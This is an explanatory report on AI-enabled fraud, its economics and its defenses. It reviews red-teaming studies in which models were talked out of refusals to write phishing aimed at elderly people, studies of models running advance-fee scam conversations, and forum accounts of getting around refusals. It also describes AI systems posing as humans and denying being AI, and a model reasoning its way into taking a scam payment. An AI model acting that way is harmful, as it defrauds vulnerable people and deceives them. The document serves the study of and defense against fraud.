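# Distribution-layer and model-layer defenses against AI-enabled fraud

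## The steps of a scam and the points where it can be stopped

Fraud is taking money or property by deception. AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which AI produced or helped produce the message, voice, image, website or conversation that deceived the victim. It can involve a cloned voice or a fake video, but much of it uses AI for more routine tasks. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the fraud networks the company had banned that year mainly used its models to translate, write messages and produce social media content, all within schemes that scammers were already running.

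A scam also needs a web address, a way to reach strangers, a phone line, and an account to receive the money, none of which an AI model supplies. Companies sell all of these, and each company has some chance of stopping the fraud. That chance depends largely on what the company can see.

The *model layer* means defenses inside an AI model, mainly *refusals*, which are trained responses that decline requests the model classifies as harmful. *Provider controls* are measures an AI company takes outside the model, such as banning accounts, checking identity or screening links. They also include filters on the model's inputs and outputs. These filters may use AI themselves, but they are distinct from the model, as Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. The *distribution layer* is the set of services a scam needs to reach victims and collect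 money: domains and hosting, advertising, phone networks and payments.

### One scam from start to finish

Suppose a scammer invents an investment firm, Alder Trade, and uses an AI system to make a fake video of a popular television presenter recommending it. If the system runs on an AI company's servers, the company can see the request, the photograph of the presenter, the finished clip, and the account and payment card used. The model may refuse the request, or the company may ban the account. The company can't see what happens to the clip after it is downloaded.

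OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to translate conversations with targets, forge passports and draw a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, and even after banning the accounts it did not know how much money the victims had lost. A scammer may also avoid AI companies altogether by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run or alter without the developer's control. Rescorla explains that users of such a model can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. No company is then monitoring this step of the scam.

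Alder Trade needs a website. The scammer buys a domain name from a registrar, which sells names to the public on behalf of a registry, the organization that runs a whole ending such as .com. The registrar can see the name, the buyer's stated details, and whether the same buyer bought forty similar names that afternoon. The hosting company, which stores the site, can read the page. The registrar, the registry and the host can each make the site unreachable, but some hosts make a business of refusing to. Qurium's *THE HUNT* describes a scam network that put its pages with "bulletproof" hosts, which shield their customers' identities.

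That network is one of two whose internal files reached journalists in a 1.9-terabyte leak. Qurium, a non-profit that investigates online abuse, worked on the files with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). The resulting investigation, Scam Empire, is the most detailed account available of how this kind of scam operates. Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ* reports that the two networks took at least $275 million from at least 32,000 people. The records begin in January 2021, so some of this evidence predates generative AI, and human agents handled the calls.

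Ruth, a retired nurse, then sees the presenter's video as an ad in her social media feed and clicks. The advertising platform can see the advertiser's account and its history, the card that pays for the ad, the video, the link, and the audience the advertiser asked for. The signs of fraud can be fairly plain. Reporters for the British consumer group Which? found scam ads on Facebook from an account that had last posted in 2021, which suggests that someone had hijacked it. The ads stayed up for two days (Cavaglieri, 2025, *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*). But scammers also try to hide these signs from the platform. In the leaked files, most of the ads came from affiliates, outside marketers who earn a fee for each victim. Qurium found them using cloaking services, which hide the real content of an ad from the general public.

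Ruth types her name and phone number into Alder Trade's form. A text arrives, apparently from a local number, inviting her to chat with her account manager. The scammer is *spoofing*, which means making a call or text appear to come from a number or name the sender does not own. A phone company can see where the traffic enters its network and how many texts the sender sends. The internet-phone firms that served the leaked call centers offered spoofing as a feature and, according to Qurium, knew where the calls came from. Once Ruth moves to the chat app, its operator can see the age of the account manager's profile and how many strangers it writes to, though encryption often hides what the messages say. The AI company may now get a second and better chance to spot the scam. OpenAI found scammers pasting in messages that seemed to come from their targets and asking ChatGPT to reply in character.

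The account manager is charming and patient. Ruth pays $250, watches it grow on a dashboard that the scammer controls, and two weeks later sends $6,000 to a company she has never paid before. This is *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, because the scammer deceived her into sending the money herself. Her bank can see the amount, the new payee and the break with her habits, and it can ask her what the payment is for, but it cannot see the video or the chat, where the account manager is telling her what to answer. (Agents in the leaked files also coached victims; one suggested saying the money was for theater tickets.) The receiving bank sees a recently opened company account that takes in money from unrelated people and empties soon afterward.

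Ruth's story is close to the standard pattern. Scamwatch's *Scam alert fake celebrity online investment scams*, an official Australian warning, lists a deepfake (an AI-made impersonation of a real person), a sign-up form, a call from an "account manager", a payment of around $250, a dashboard showing small profits, and invented fees when the victim tries to withdraw. The sums can grow far beyond Ruth's. *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (Foran, 2026) describes an 86-year-old woman who saw Canada's prime minister in a Facebook ad and put in $350. She then got a call saying it had tripled, and over the following months she handed over everything she had, including $300,000 from a new mortgage.

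No single company sees the whole scam. The platform sees the ad and the bank sees the payment, so each can plausibly say that the decisive evidence was elsewhere. Cavaglieri describes a former police officer from Belfast who lost £2,350 after seeing deepfake ads. Her bank, Halifax, warned her about scams when she made the transfers, but she went ahead. When she asked for a refund, Halifax sent her to ClearBank, which had processed the transfers, and ClearBank sent her to the exchange Crypto.com, where the scammers had helped her open an account. Halifax covered the loss only after Which? took up the case.

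### The scammer's takings as a formula

To compare defenses that work at such different points, it helps to write the scam down as a sum:

expected takings = attempts × share delivered × share of recipients persuaded × share of payments that clear × average loss

profit = expected takings − the scammer's costs

An attempt is one message, call or showing of an ad aimed at one person. Suppose Alder Trade makes a million attempts and 60% get through. One in 10,000 recipients, or 60 people, decides to pay, and half of their payments clear. These 30 victims lose an average of $6,000 each, so Alder Trade takes in $180,000. If ads, staff and middlemen cost $120,000, the profit is $60,000.

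Since the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the takings. The effect on profit is larger. If Alder Trade's costs stayed the same, a one-third fall in takings would eliminate its profit, so a defense can make a scam not worth running while still letting most of it through. How often that happens depends on real margins, and the leak gives only partial information about them. The larger of the two networks took $247 million from nearly 27,000 people, or about $9,100 each. It paid affiliates roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit, and Qurium (2025) found that 7% of people who signed up made one. A thousand sign-ups would therefore yield 70 depositors and about $640,000, of which $70,000 would go on marketing. The network also paid for salaries, offices and payment services, but a business that spends 11% of its takings on finding customers can probably absorb a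 fairly large drop in takings.

AI can act on several of these terms, and the clearest measurements concern cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) applied a shorter version of the same formula to phishing, emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link. It calculated revenue per email as the payoff times the chance of a click times the chance that a click leads to money. In a trial with 101 participants, emails from human experts and emails from an AI system each had a 54% click rate. The experts needed half an hour per email, while the AI system needed about a minute of human time and five cents in other costs. On the study's middle assumptions ($136 per success, 2.35% of clicks paying off, Russian wages), either kind of email brings in about $1.70, so the expert loses a dollar per email and the AI user makes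 about $1.58. These profit figures are uncertain because the 2.35% comes from lawful marketing and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into cash. The finding that the AI matched the experts' click rate with far less labor is more reliable.

The same seems to hold for conversation, which used to require a person at a keyboard. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten recent models play a scammer who gives away furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in a simulated payment, at about 2.5 cents each. The buyers were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture, so the payment rate is weak evidence of how often people would pay. The cost is more useful, because when an attempt costs next to nothing, a scammer can make up for a fall in the share of messages that get through by making more attempts.

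The table gives the factor on which each main defense acts most directly.

| Defense | Company | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | AI company (model layer) | Attempts and share persuaded; also raises costs |
| Account bans, identity checks, link screening | AI company (provider controls) | Attempts; also raises costs |
| Suspending a domain or removing a site | Registrar, registry or host | Share delivered, since the link goes dead |
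| Advertiser verification (an identity check before ads run) and ad removal | Advertising platform | Attempts and share delivered |
| Blocking spoofed calls and texts | Phone company | Share delivered |
| Warnings before a payment | Victim's bank | Share persuaded |
| Delaying, refusing or freezing payments | Either bank, or a crypto exchange | Share that clears, and average loss |

Timing also matters, because a scammer's costs build up as the scam proceeds. A platform that rejects Alder Trade's ad saves the scammer the price of running it, whereas by the time a bank stops the payment, the scammer has already paid for ads, a website and weeks of chat. In the larger leaked network, the call center owed the affiliate $1,000 as soon as a victim deposited about $250. If a bank let that first deposit through and stopped everything after it, the call center would lose about $750 on that victim,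 before paying its own staff.

### Displacement, and gross and net reduction

Scammers often try something else when a scam fails, which the discussion so far leaves out. *Displacement* is the movement of fraud to another channel, provider, country or method after someone blocks one. In 2017, well before generative AI, Israel outlawed binary options, a form of trading that many fraudulent firms sold. Many scammers then moved to Ukraine, Bulgaria, Georgia and Albania and opened new call centers there, according to Qurium. AI companies see displacement on a smaller scale. OpenAI reports that scam centers very often respond to a ban by changing some of their behavior and trying to start again.

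*Gross reduction* is the fall in fraud where a measure applies. *Net reduction* is what remains after subtracting the displaced fraud:

net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − share displaced)

An advertising platform might introduce identity checks and cut losses through its ads by $10 million a year. If scammers recover $7 million of that through a rival platform, the share displaced is 0.7 and the net reduction is $3 million. The share can exceed 1, which means total losses have risen, for instance because the measure pushed scammers toward a method that takes more from each victim. A company can usually count its own gross reduction easily, but the displaced fraud appears in someone else's figures or goes unrecorded. A company's announcement of how much fraud it has stopped is therefore best read as a gross number unless it says otherwise.

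Payment defenses may cause less displacement than the others. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews older research on cybercrime, including a study of email spam in which a handful of banks handled the vast majority of purchases. Accounts, web traffic and servers were cheap to replace, but ways of collecting money were scarce. Reporting on the leaked call centers partly fits this pattern. The South African newsroom amaBhungane describes fake trading platforms under constant pressure to secure payment providers. Yet the same call centers got around cautious high-street banks by using cryptocurrency, online-only banks and chains of front companies across several countries, so scarce payment channels can still have substitutes.

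In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that prevention should happen mainly at the later points, where attackers use a model's output, because the model lacks the context to judge a request. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that many measures belong in the surrounding system but argues that some work best inside the model, and that ruling out either in advance is a mistake.

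## How much fraud depends on AI

A refusal can only stop fraud that needs a model's help. The most that model-layer defenses could prevent is therefore the fraud that would not happen, or would earn less, if scammers had no AI. This can be much less than the fraud in which AI played some part. Suppose Alder Trade's fake video of the presenter brings in $180,000, and a still photograph with an invented quotation would have brought in $120,000. AI was involved in all $180,000 of the losses, but only $60,000 depended on it. In general:

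AI-dependent losses = total losses × share lost to scams that use AI × share of that money that scammers could not have taken without AI

For Alder Trade, the last share is one-third. This is an upper bound because it assumes that scammers cannot get AI anywhere, even from open-weight models. Official counts of AI-related fraud are relevant only to the middle share, and they are poor evidence even for that. Evidence on the last share is indirect and comes from experiments and from people who have worked in scam compounds. These are sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates run online fraud, often with trafficked workers.

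### What the official counts measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints tagged as mentioning AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of the approximately one million complaints IC3 received in 2025 and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment fraud accounts for most of the losses in the tagged complaints.

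| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (hijacking or imitating business email to divert payments) | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
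| Employment | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

(The AI figures for all crime types add up to only about $799 million, so the breakdown leaves out some of the tagged losses.)

These numbers are too low in one respect, because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. After losing her money, Ruth might recognize that the presenter's video was fake, but she couldn't know whether a model wrote the account manager's messages. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

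The numbers are too high in another respect. IC3 applies the tag to any complaint that mentions AI. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot" would count, even if the scammer used no AI. The total also includes 763 complaints of harassment or stalking and 95 of threats of violence, which are mostly not fraud. Where a scammer did use AI, the complaint cannot show whether the victim would have paid without it.

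The age figures show little sign that AI shifts losses toward older people. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, people aged 60 and over lost $352 million in complaints tagged as AI-linked. They accounted for 39% of losses in those complaints and 37% of losses overall.

British fraud reports that identify AI as an enabler rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, an increase of 395%. The City of London Police gave these figures when announcing the first annual assessment by Report Fraud, the national reporting service. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London security think tank, quotes a 370% rise from the same assessment, and the reason for the lower figure is unclear. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, warned that AI scams had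 risen by almost 400% in a year, probably using the same count, as Investment Week reported in *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026).

The rise is large but starts from a very small base. Losses in these reports grew from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, which is 0.3% of the £3.2 billion in fraud losses that Report Fraud recorded overall. According to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), 34,673 people reported investment fraud in calendar year 2025. Even if all 956 AI reports concerned investments, they would equal less than 3% of that number.

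Some of the growth may also come from better recording. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud partway through the year. The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* describes a 417% jump in losses from hacked accounts, which police attributed largely to changes in how victims report incidents. Police were explaining the hacking losses, not the AI count, but the AI count spans the same changeover.

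The American share of losses (4.3%) is about fourteen times the British share. The two services probably record AI use differently, since scammers' habits are unlikely to differ that much between two rich English-speaking countries. Neither share is therefore likely to be a good estimate of how much fraud uses AI.

### What scam compounds use AI for

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025). Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, and 30 held more senior or specialized roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. All had worked on romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance with someone and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

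The interviews covered AI from late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Thirty of them described using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach it. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers used the chatbot mainly to rewrite rough drafts in a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional, to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and to draft replies to victims' messages. Face-swapping software was also routine in short "verification" video calls. Other uses were still at the trial stage, including AI-written variations on the "wrong number" text that opens many of these scams, and chats in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. OpenAI's account of the Cambodian network fits this pattern.

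People still ran the scam. A worker chose what to paste and what to send, and screened targets for wealth and loneliness. Once a victim trusted the worker, a senior specialist took over and persuaded the victim to invest. Interviewees consistently said this last stage was too important to automate, since one mistake could waste weeks of work. The researchers heard of AI automating first contact, but not of AI handling all of the trust-building or an entire scam.

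In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. Gressel and colleagues consider this work ready for automation because it is repetitive, scripted and text-based. But the 87% is a share of the division's staff, not the share of fraud that depends on AI. The same features let syndicates do the work without AI. A Malaysian survivor recalled that managers gave workers scripted dialogues to copy and paste. A Chinese survivor had heard that a replica investment website cost a little over $200 on the shopping site Taobao.

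The interviewees came through charities, survivor networks and the researchers' own contacts, so they are not a random sample, and other kinds of fraud may use AI less. Still, their accounts suggest that most romance-baiting scams use AI, whereas only 2% of the romance losses reported to the FBI are tagged as involving AI. The FBI was probably right that victims fail to notice much of the AI use.

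### AI against human scammers

If AI is no more persuasive than a human scammer, scammers who lost access to it would need more time but would not necessarily defraud fewer people. Two experiments directly compare how persuasive AI and humans are.

The 2024 trial in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* is now mainly of historical interest. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for both expert-written and AI-written emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. The participants were mostly students and others connected with universities. They had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers were testing phishing.

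For each person, the AI system searched the web, built a profile and wrote an individual email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The experts wrote a single email inviting all 25 people in their group to apply for research posts. The trial found no difference in clicks between the experts' general email and the individually researched ones, but with groups this small it could easily have missed a real gap of 20 percentage points in either direction.

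The shared email also complicates the cost comparison. The study's profit calculation counted half an hour of expert work for every recipient, but 25 people got the same email, so the work comes to just over a minute each. With that correction, on the study's middle assumptions, the experts would make about $1.61 per recipient, slightly more than the AI system's $1.58. The study argues, plausibly, that one general email would do badly with a larger, more varied audience. If so, AI's cost advantage appears mainly when the targets differ a good deal from one another. A scammer would also have to email about 10,200 people to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of developing the tool.

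In a test closer to a real scam, Gressel and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two new partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent delayed its replies, made small typing errors and went offline at night. Both partners followed a plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI partner (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

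This is the best evidence that AI can build trust better than people can, but it is weaker than the percentages make it look. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers expect real scammers to do better. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may have affected the result. Another ten people had dropped out, nobody risked any money, and participants were told to keep chatting, which removed the stage at which most targets of a real scam stop replying.

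Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best available, so repeating them with current models would probably favor AI more. Squire's simulation used newer models but no human buyers or scammers.

### Volume, persuasion, language and labor

AI could raise a scammer's profit by helping them make more attempts, persuade a larger share of targets, operate in new languages or replace paid work. If scammers lost access to AI, these effects would not all disappear in the same way.

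AI plausibly increases the volume of fraud, but the effect is hard to measure. Oliver Little of the City of London Police told members of the London Assembly that technology lets fraudsters target far more people, after which "it's a numbers game", as EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters* reported. But he added that many basic frauds still work. AI-generated text also removes only one of the limits on volume. Fraudsters still need accounts to send the extra messages from, and compounds paid $70 to $100 for the identities behind a set of social media or dating profiles.

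AI can also lead victims to a scam when the scammer has not used it. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies. RUSI reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT included some of these sites in its answers to shoppers. Training a model to refuse scammers' requests would not help here, because the request comes from the customer.

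Cloned voices and fake celebrity videos are the clearest candidates for persuasion that depends on AI, since a scammer cannot easily produce either by hand. Yet victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses to the FBI from "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. Fake celebrity videos matter more, since they are common in the British reports of AI-enabled investment fraud, the largest group in that count. But neither experiment tested these videos, so it is unknown how many of those victims would have responded to an ordinary ad.

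Without AI, scammers might lose the most victims among people whose languages they don't speak. Workers in a scam compound who write only Chinese and English cannot keep up a month-long romance in Portuguese without help. Ordinary translation software or bilingual recruits could do some of what AI does for them, though probably less convincingly.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for model access. Squire's figure of 2.5 cents per conversation does not necessarily contradict this, since a romance scam lasts weeks and can take several model calls for each message. The insiders spoke in 2024 and 2025, and falling prices may since have made AI cheaper than the workers. While the workers were cheaper, taking AI away from a compound would mostly have meant more work for coerced people,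 and much of the stolen money would still have come in.

The most that model-layer defenses could prevent in American investment fraud therefore depends heavily on the share of AI-assisted losses that would not have happened without AI, which none of these studies measured. If scammers used AI only in the 7.3% of losses where victims noticed it, and half of those losses depended on it, perfect model-layer defenses would have prevented about $316 million in losses in 2025. If every investment scammer used AI, the figure would be $865 million if a tenth of losses depended on it and $4.3 billion if half did. Widespread use is the more believable assumption, given the interviews. For written conversation in a language the scammer already knows, the dependent share is probably closer to a tenth than to a half, because trained people can do the same work. It could be much higher for fake videos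 and foreign languages.

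## Refusals inside AI models

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After this stage, the model will continue almost any text, including a scam. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, partly by using example requests paired with the replies the developer wants. For requests the developer considers harmful, the wanted reply is a refusal. Developers also commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several replies to the same request and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

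Both methods adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely each reply is. Refusal is therefore a matter of probability, and a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same request several times. It refused in one run, reasoning that the earlier questions pointed to malicious intent, but supplied the technical details in another.

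A model responding to a request can use the conversation so far, any attached files, and standing instructions from the service's developer. It normally has no information about who is asking, where a link leads, or who will receive the finished message. Alder Trade's account manager might ask a model to add warmth to a note telling Ruth that her account is doing well and that he is free to talk until six. Nothing in the note distinguishes him from a real financial adviser.

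Gressel and colleagues found the same problem when they ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The filters flagged none of the conversations, which looked like friendly chat. Filters are separate from a model's own refusals, but they check much the same text.

### The argument from missing context

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that better training cannot solve this problem. One of their examples is an email about a project deadline that asks the reader to click a link. An office manager and a scammer could send exactly the same email. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the scammer has no reason to show the model. A model that gets the same request from both people has to treat them alike. It can stop the phishing only by refusing to write such emails for anyone, which would deprive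 honest users, including marketers, of a useful tool.

This goes further than the usual complaint that users can trick models into ignoring their training, because even a model whose refusals nobody could get around would write the deadline email. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer later defenses, such as email scanners and lists of blocked links.

They allow a few exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the user does with it. Sexual images of adults are a harder case. A model can't tell whether the person shown has consented, but many developers refuse all such requests anyway and accept the loss of the legitimate ones. Whether a refusal is worthwhile therefore depends on what each kind of mistake costs. As a rough rule, refusing a type of request makes sense when

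p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of people making the request who are scammers, H is the loss that refusing one scammer prevents, and C is the cost of refusing one honest user. If one in 1,000 people who want a deadline email is a scammer, refusing them all pays off only if H is more than 999 times C. The sum looks very different for a text message in a named bank's voice that asks for a passcode, because few honest people need one.

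*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the May 2024 reply by Cullen O'Keefe mentioned earlier, argues that certain measures belong inside the model. Some fraud cases support this claim. A request for a video of a real television presenter recommending Alder Trade involves both a real person and an investment endorsement, so a model has far more information for judging it than it does with an email. Gressel and colleagues found that systems from all the major vendors posed as humans and denied being AI even when asked directly. Developers could train a model to answer that question honestly without it needing outside context or having to infer the user's intent.

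Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much a user's stated purpose affects the help AI models give with fraud. They wrote scripts of twelve requests each, covering romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scripts. Each script had two versions that asked for the same information, one open about the crime and the other giving an innocent purpose. The researchers tried the scripts on 14 models, for 20,088 evaluations in total, and had another AI model grade how usable the answers were, from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that carries out the task almost unaided).

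The innocent versions scored 0.86 points higher on average. For identity theft, the score rose from 1.17, close to refusing everything, to 1.89. So refusals depend a good deal on scammers revealing their purpose, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But hiding the purpose usually did not produce anything a scammer could use straight away. Across both versions, 88.5% of responses were refusals or generic information, and 5.6% were ready to use.

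Refusals worked better in these tests than the context argument might suggest, but the results probably overstate how well refusals work in practice. The scripts asked for help with each stage of a crime, from planning to avoiding detection, and many of those requests look more suspicious than a request to write an ordinary email. The scripts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real scammer would adapt to the model's answers.

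### Phishing emails for older people

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested whether six models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) would write scam messages aimed at older people. They gave each model ten examples of each of four types of request, for a total of 240 trials. One type was an open request for a phishing email, and another was a request for a deceptive message that didn't mention a criminal purpose. The other two were attempts to talk the model out of refusing. A separate model graded the replies and counted any phishing message as compliance, even if it came with a disclaimer.

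GPT-5 and Claude complied least. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time with at least one type of request. Each type had only ten examples, and complying with seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. The exact rates therefore mean little, but it is fairly safe to conclude that several leading models of 2025 often wrote scam messages on request.

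Stating the intention openly made a difference here too, though not always. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, produced with Heiding, reports that five of the six chatbots its reporters tested mostly refused when a request made clear that the aim was to defraud older people. The sixth, Grok, wrote a phishing email but warned the reporter not to use it in the real world. Heiding and Lermen also give an example in which Meta's chatbot wrote the email without any warning, although it was told that the purpose was to scam people.

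The researchers then sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three of them. Twelve of the 268 emails got a click, each from a different person, so 11% of the volunteers clicked.

| Company or model behind the email | Emails sent | Clicks |
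|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| GPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

The rows add up to 269 emails, one more than the stated total. The emails differed in content as well as in which model wrote them, so the counts are poor evidence of which model is most persuasive. The counts do show that GPT and Claude, the models that complied least in the first experiment, still wrote dozens of phishing emails for the second.

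Heiding and Lermen did not send any human-written emails for comparison, so the 11% click rate doesn't show whether AI made the phishing more effective. In the 2024 trial described earlier, ordinary phishing emails had a 12% click rate among a mostly student group. People who click also don't necessarily lose money. One participant who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. On the other hand, people who know they are in a study about emails may be more careful than usual, so the true click rate could be higher.

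### Current models in a scam conversation

All six of those models now have successors. The most recent test is Squire's furniture-scam simulation from November 2026, in which each of the ten models played the seller in 120 conversations. The instructions told the seller to get the buyer to pay a delivery fee and to discourage pickup. They never used the word "scam" and included no attempt to get around refusals.

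Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 conversations. Meta's Muse Spark stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55. GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never refused, and their simulated buyers paid in advance in 75% and 65% of conversations, respectively.

In the 2025 results, Grok 4 was one of the models that often wrote phishing messages, and GPT-5 was one of the two that complied least. Grok and GPT have since swapped places. Both the models and the task have changed, so it is hard to tell which explains the difference. But regulators and buyers of AI services shouldn't assume that a model that refuses to write phishing emails will also refuse to run a scam.

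A model that conducts the whole conversation has more information about the scam than one that writes a single email, so missing context might matter less. In 472 conversations, the seller model identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. The buyer paid in 133 of these and did not pay in the other 339. Before taking one payment, Sonnet reasoned that the sale seemed legitimate because it intended to deliver the furniture, although it had no furniture and no means of delivering it. Squire argues that the models should have assessed the buyer's risk instead of their own honesty.

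However, the seller model still wasn't told that the furniture didn't exist, and honest sellers sometimes charge for delivery. The same model also played both seller and buyer, so a high payment rate could reflect a gullible buyer as much as a willing seller. In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller suspected a test, which may have made some models look safer than they are.

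### Recognizing phishing and writing it anyway

In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) looked more systematically at the gap between recognizing fraud and refusing to help with it. They had five open-weight models label 70,015 requests as phishing or harmless. They then gave eight open-weight models, including the same five, 800 requests for phishing web pages, emails, text messages and phone scripts. The table covers the five models that did both tasks. Its last column averages the published rates for the four kinds of request.

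| Model | Phishing requests labeled harmless | Harmless requests labeled phishing | Phishing requests that produced usable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 26.0% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.0% | 5.4% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.1% | 6.4% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 73% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.8% | 20.7% | 86% |

As a labeler, Phi-3 missed fewer than 1% of the phishing requests, yet it produced usable phishing content for 86% of the requests it received. A model can have all the information it needs to classify a request correctly and still comply, because its developer didn't train it thoroughly enough, or at all, to refuse that kind of request. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't cover this failure, and more training could in principle correct it.

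The labeling figures are somewhat inflated because, for most requests, the "correct" label was the majority vote of the same five models. A model's accuracy therefore partly measures its agreement with the others. The study's highest success rate, 98.5% for phone scripts, comes from Vicuna 13B, which did no labeling, so that rate is not evidence of a gap. The highest rate among the five models in the table is 91.5%, for Phi-3's phone scripts.

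All eight models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. That matters less than it would for hosted models, because developers can't withdraw open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

### Where refused scammers go

A scammer whose request is refused by one AI model can try another. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how people on cybercrime forums deal with refusals. They collected 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added a sample running to July 2026.

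Forum users had some early success getting around refusals, but from late 2024 they increasingly complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. Many reported that DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than the American models. Others moved to open-weight models they could run offline, although these were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse answers. Sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but people claiming to be the developers of one admitted it was an old open-weight model without restrictions.

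Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals add enough cost and friction to hold back novices and make large-scale misuse harder, but do not deter motivated attackers. Each workaround soon stops working, which is good evidence of friction. They also found few novices succeeding with AI, but this is harder to interpret because many novices got little out of chatbots even when the chatbots answered. Public forums also provide little information about organized groups. The scam compounds described in the previous section mostly used ChatGPT to translate and polish messages, and there is little reason for a model to refuse those requests.

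Scammers who switch models probably lose less quality now than they did then, at least in short conversations. In Squire's simulation, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) obtained payment in more than 80% of their conversations without being altered to remove refusals. Switching wouldn't cost a scammer more, either. Each payment cost less than half a cent to obtain with DeepSeek or GLM and about 13 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, which obtained payment far less often.

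Scammers can also use models that someone has retrained not to refuse. Mai and colleagues included two such models among the 14 they tested, and 22.5% of the responses from those two were ready to use, compared with 5.6% across all 14. Both were fairly small, so a stronger model retrained in the same way would probably be more useful to a scammer.

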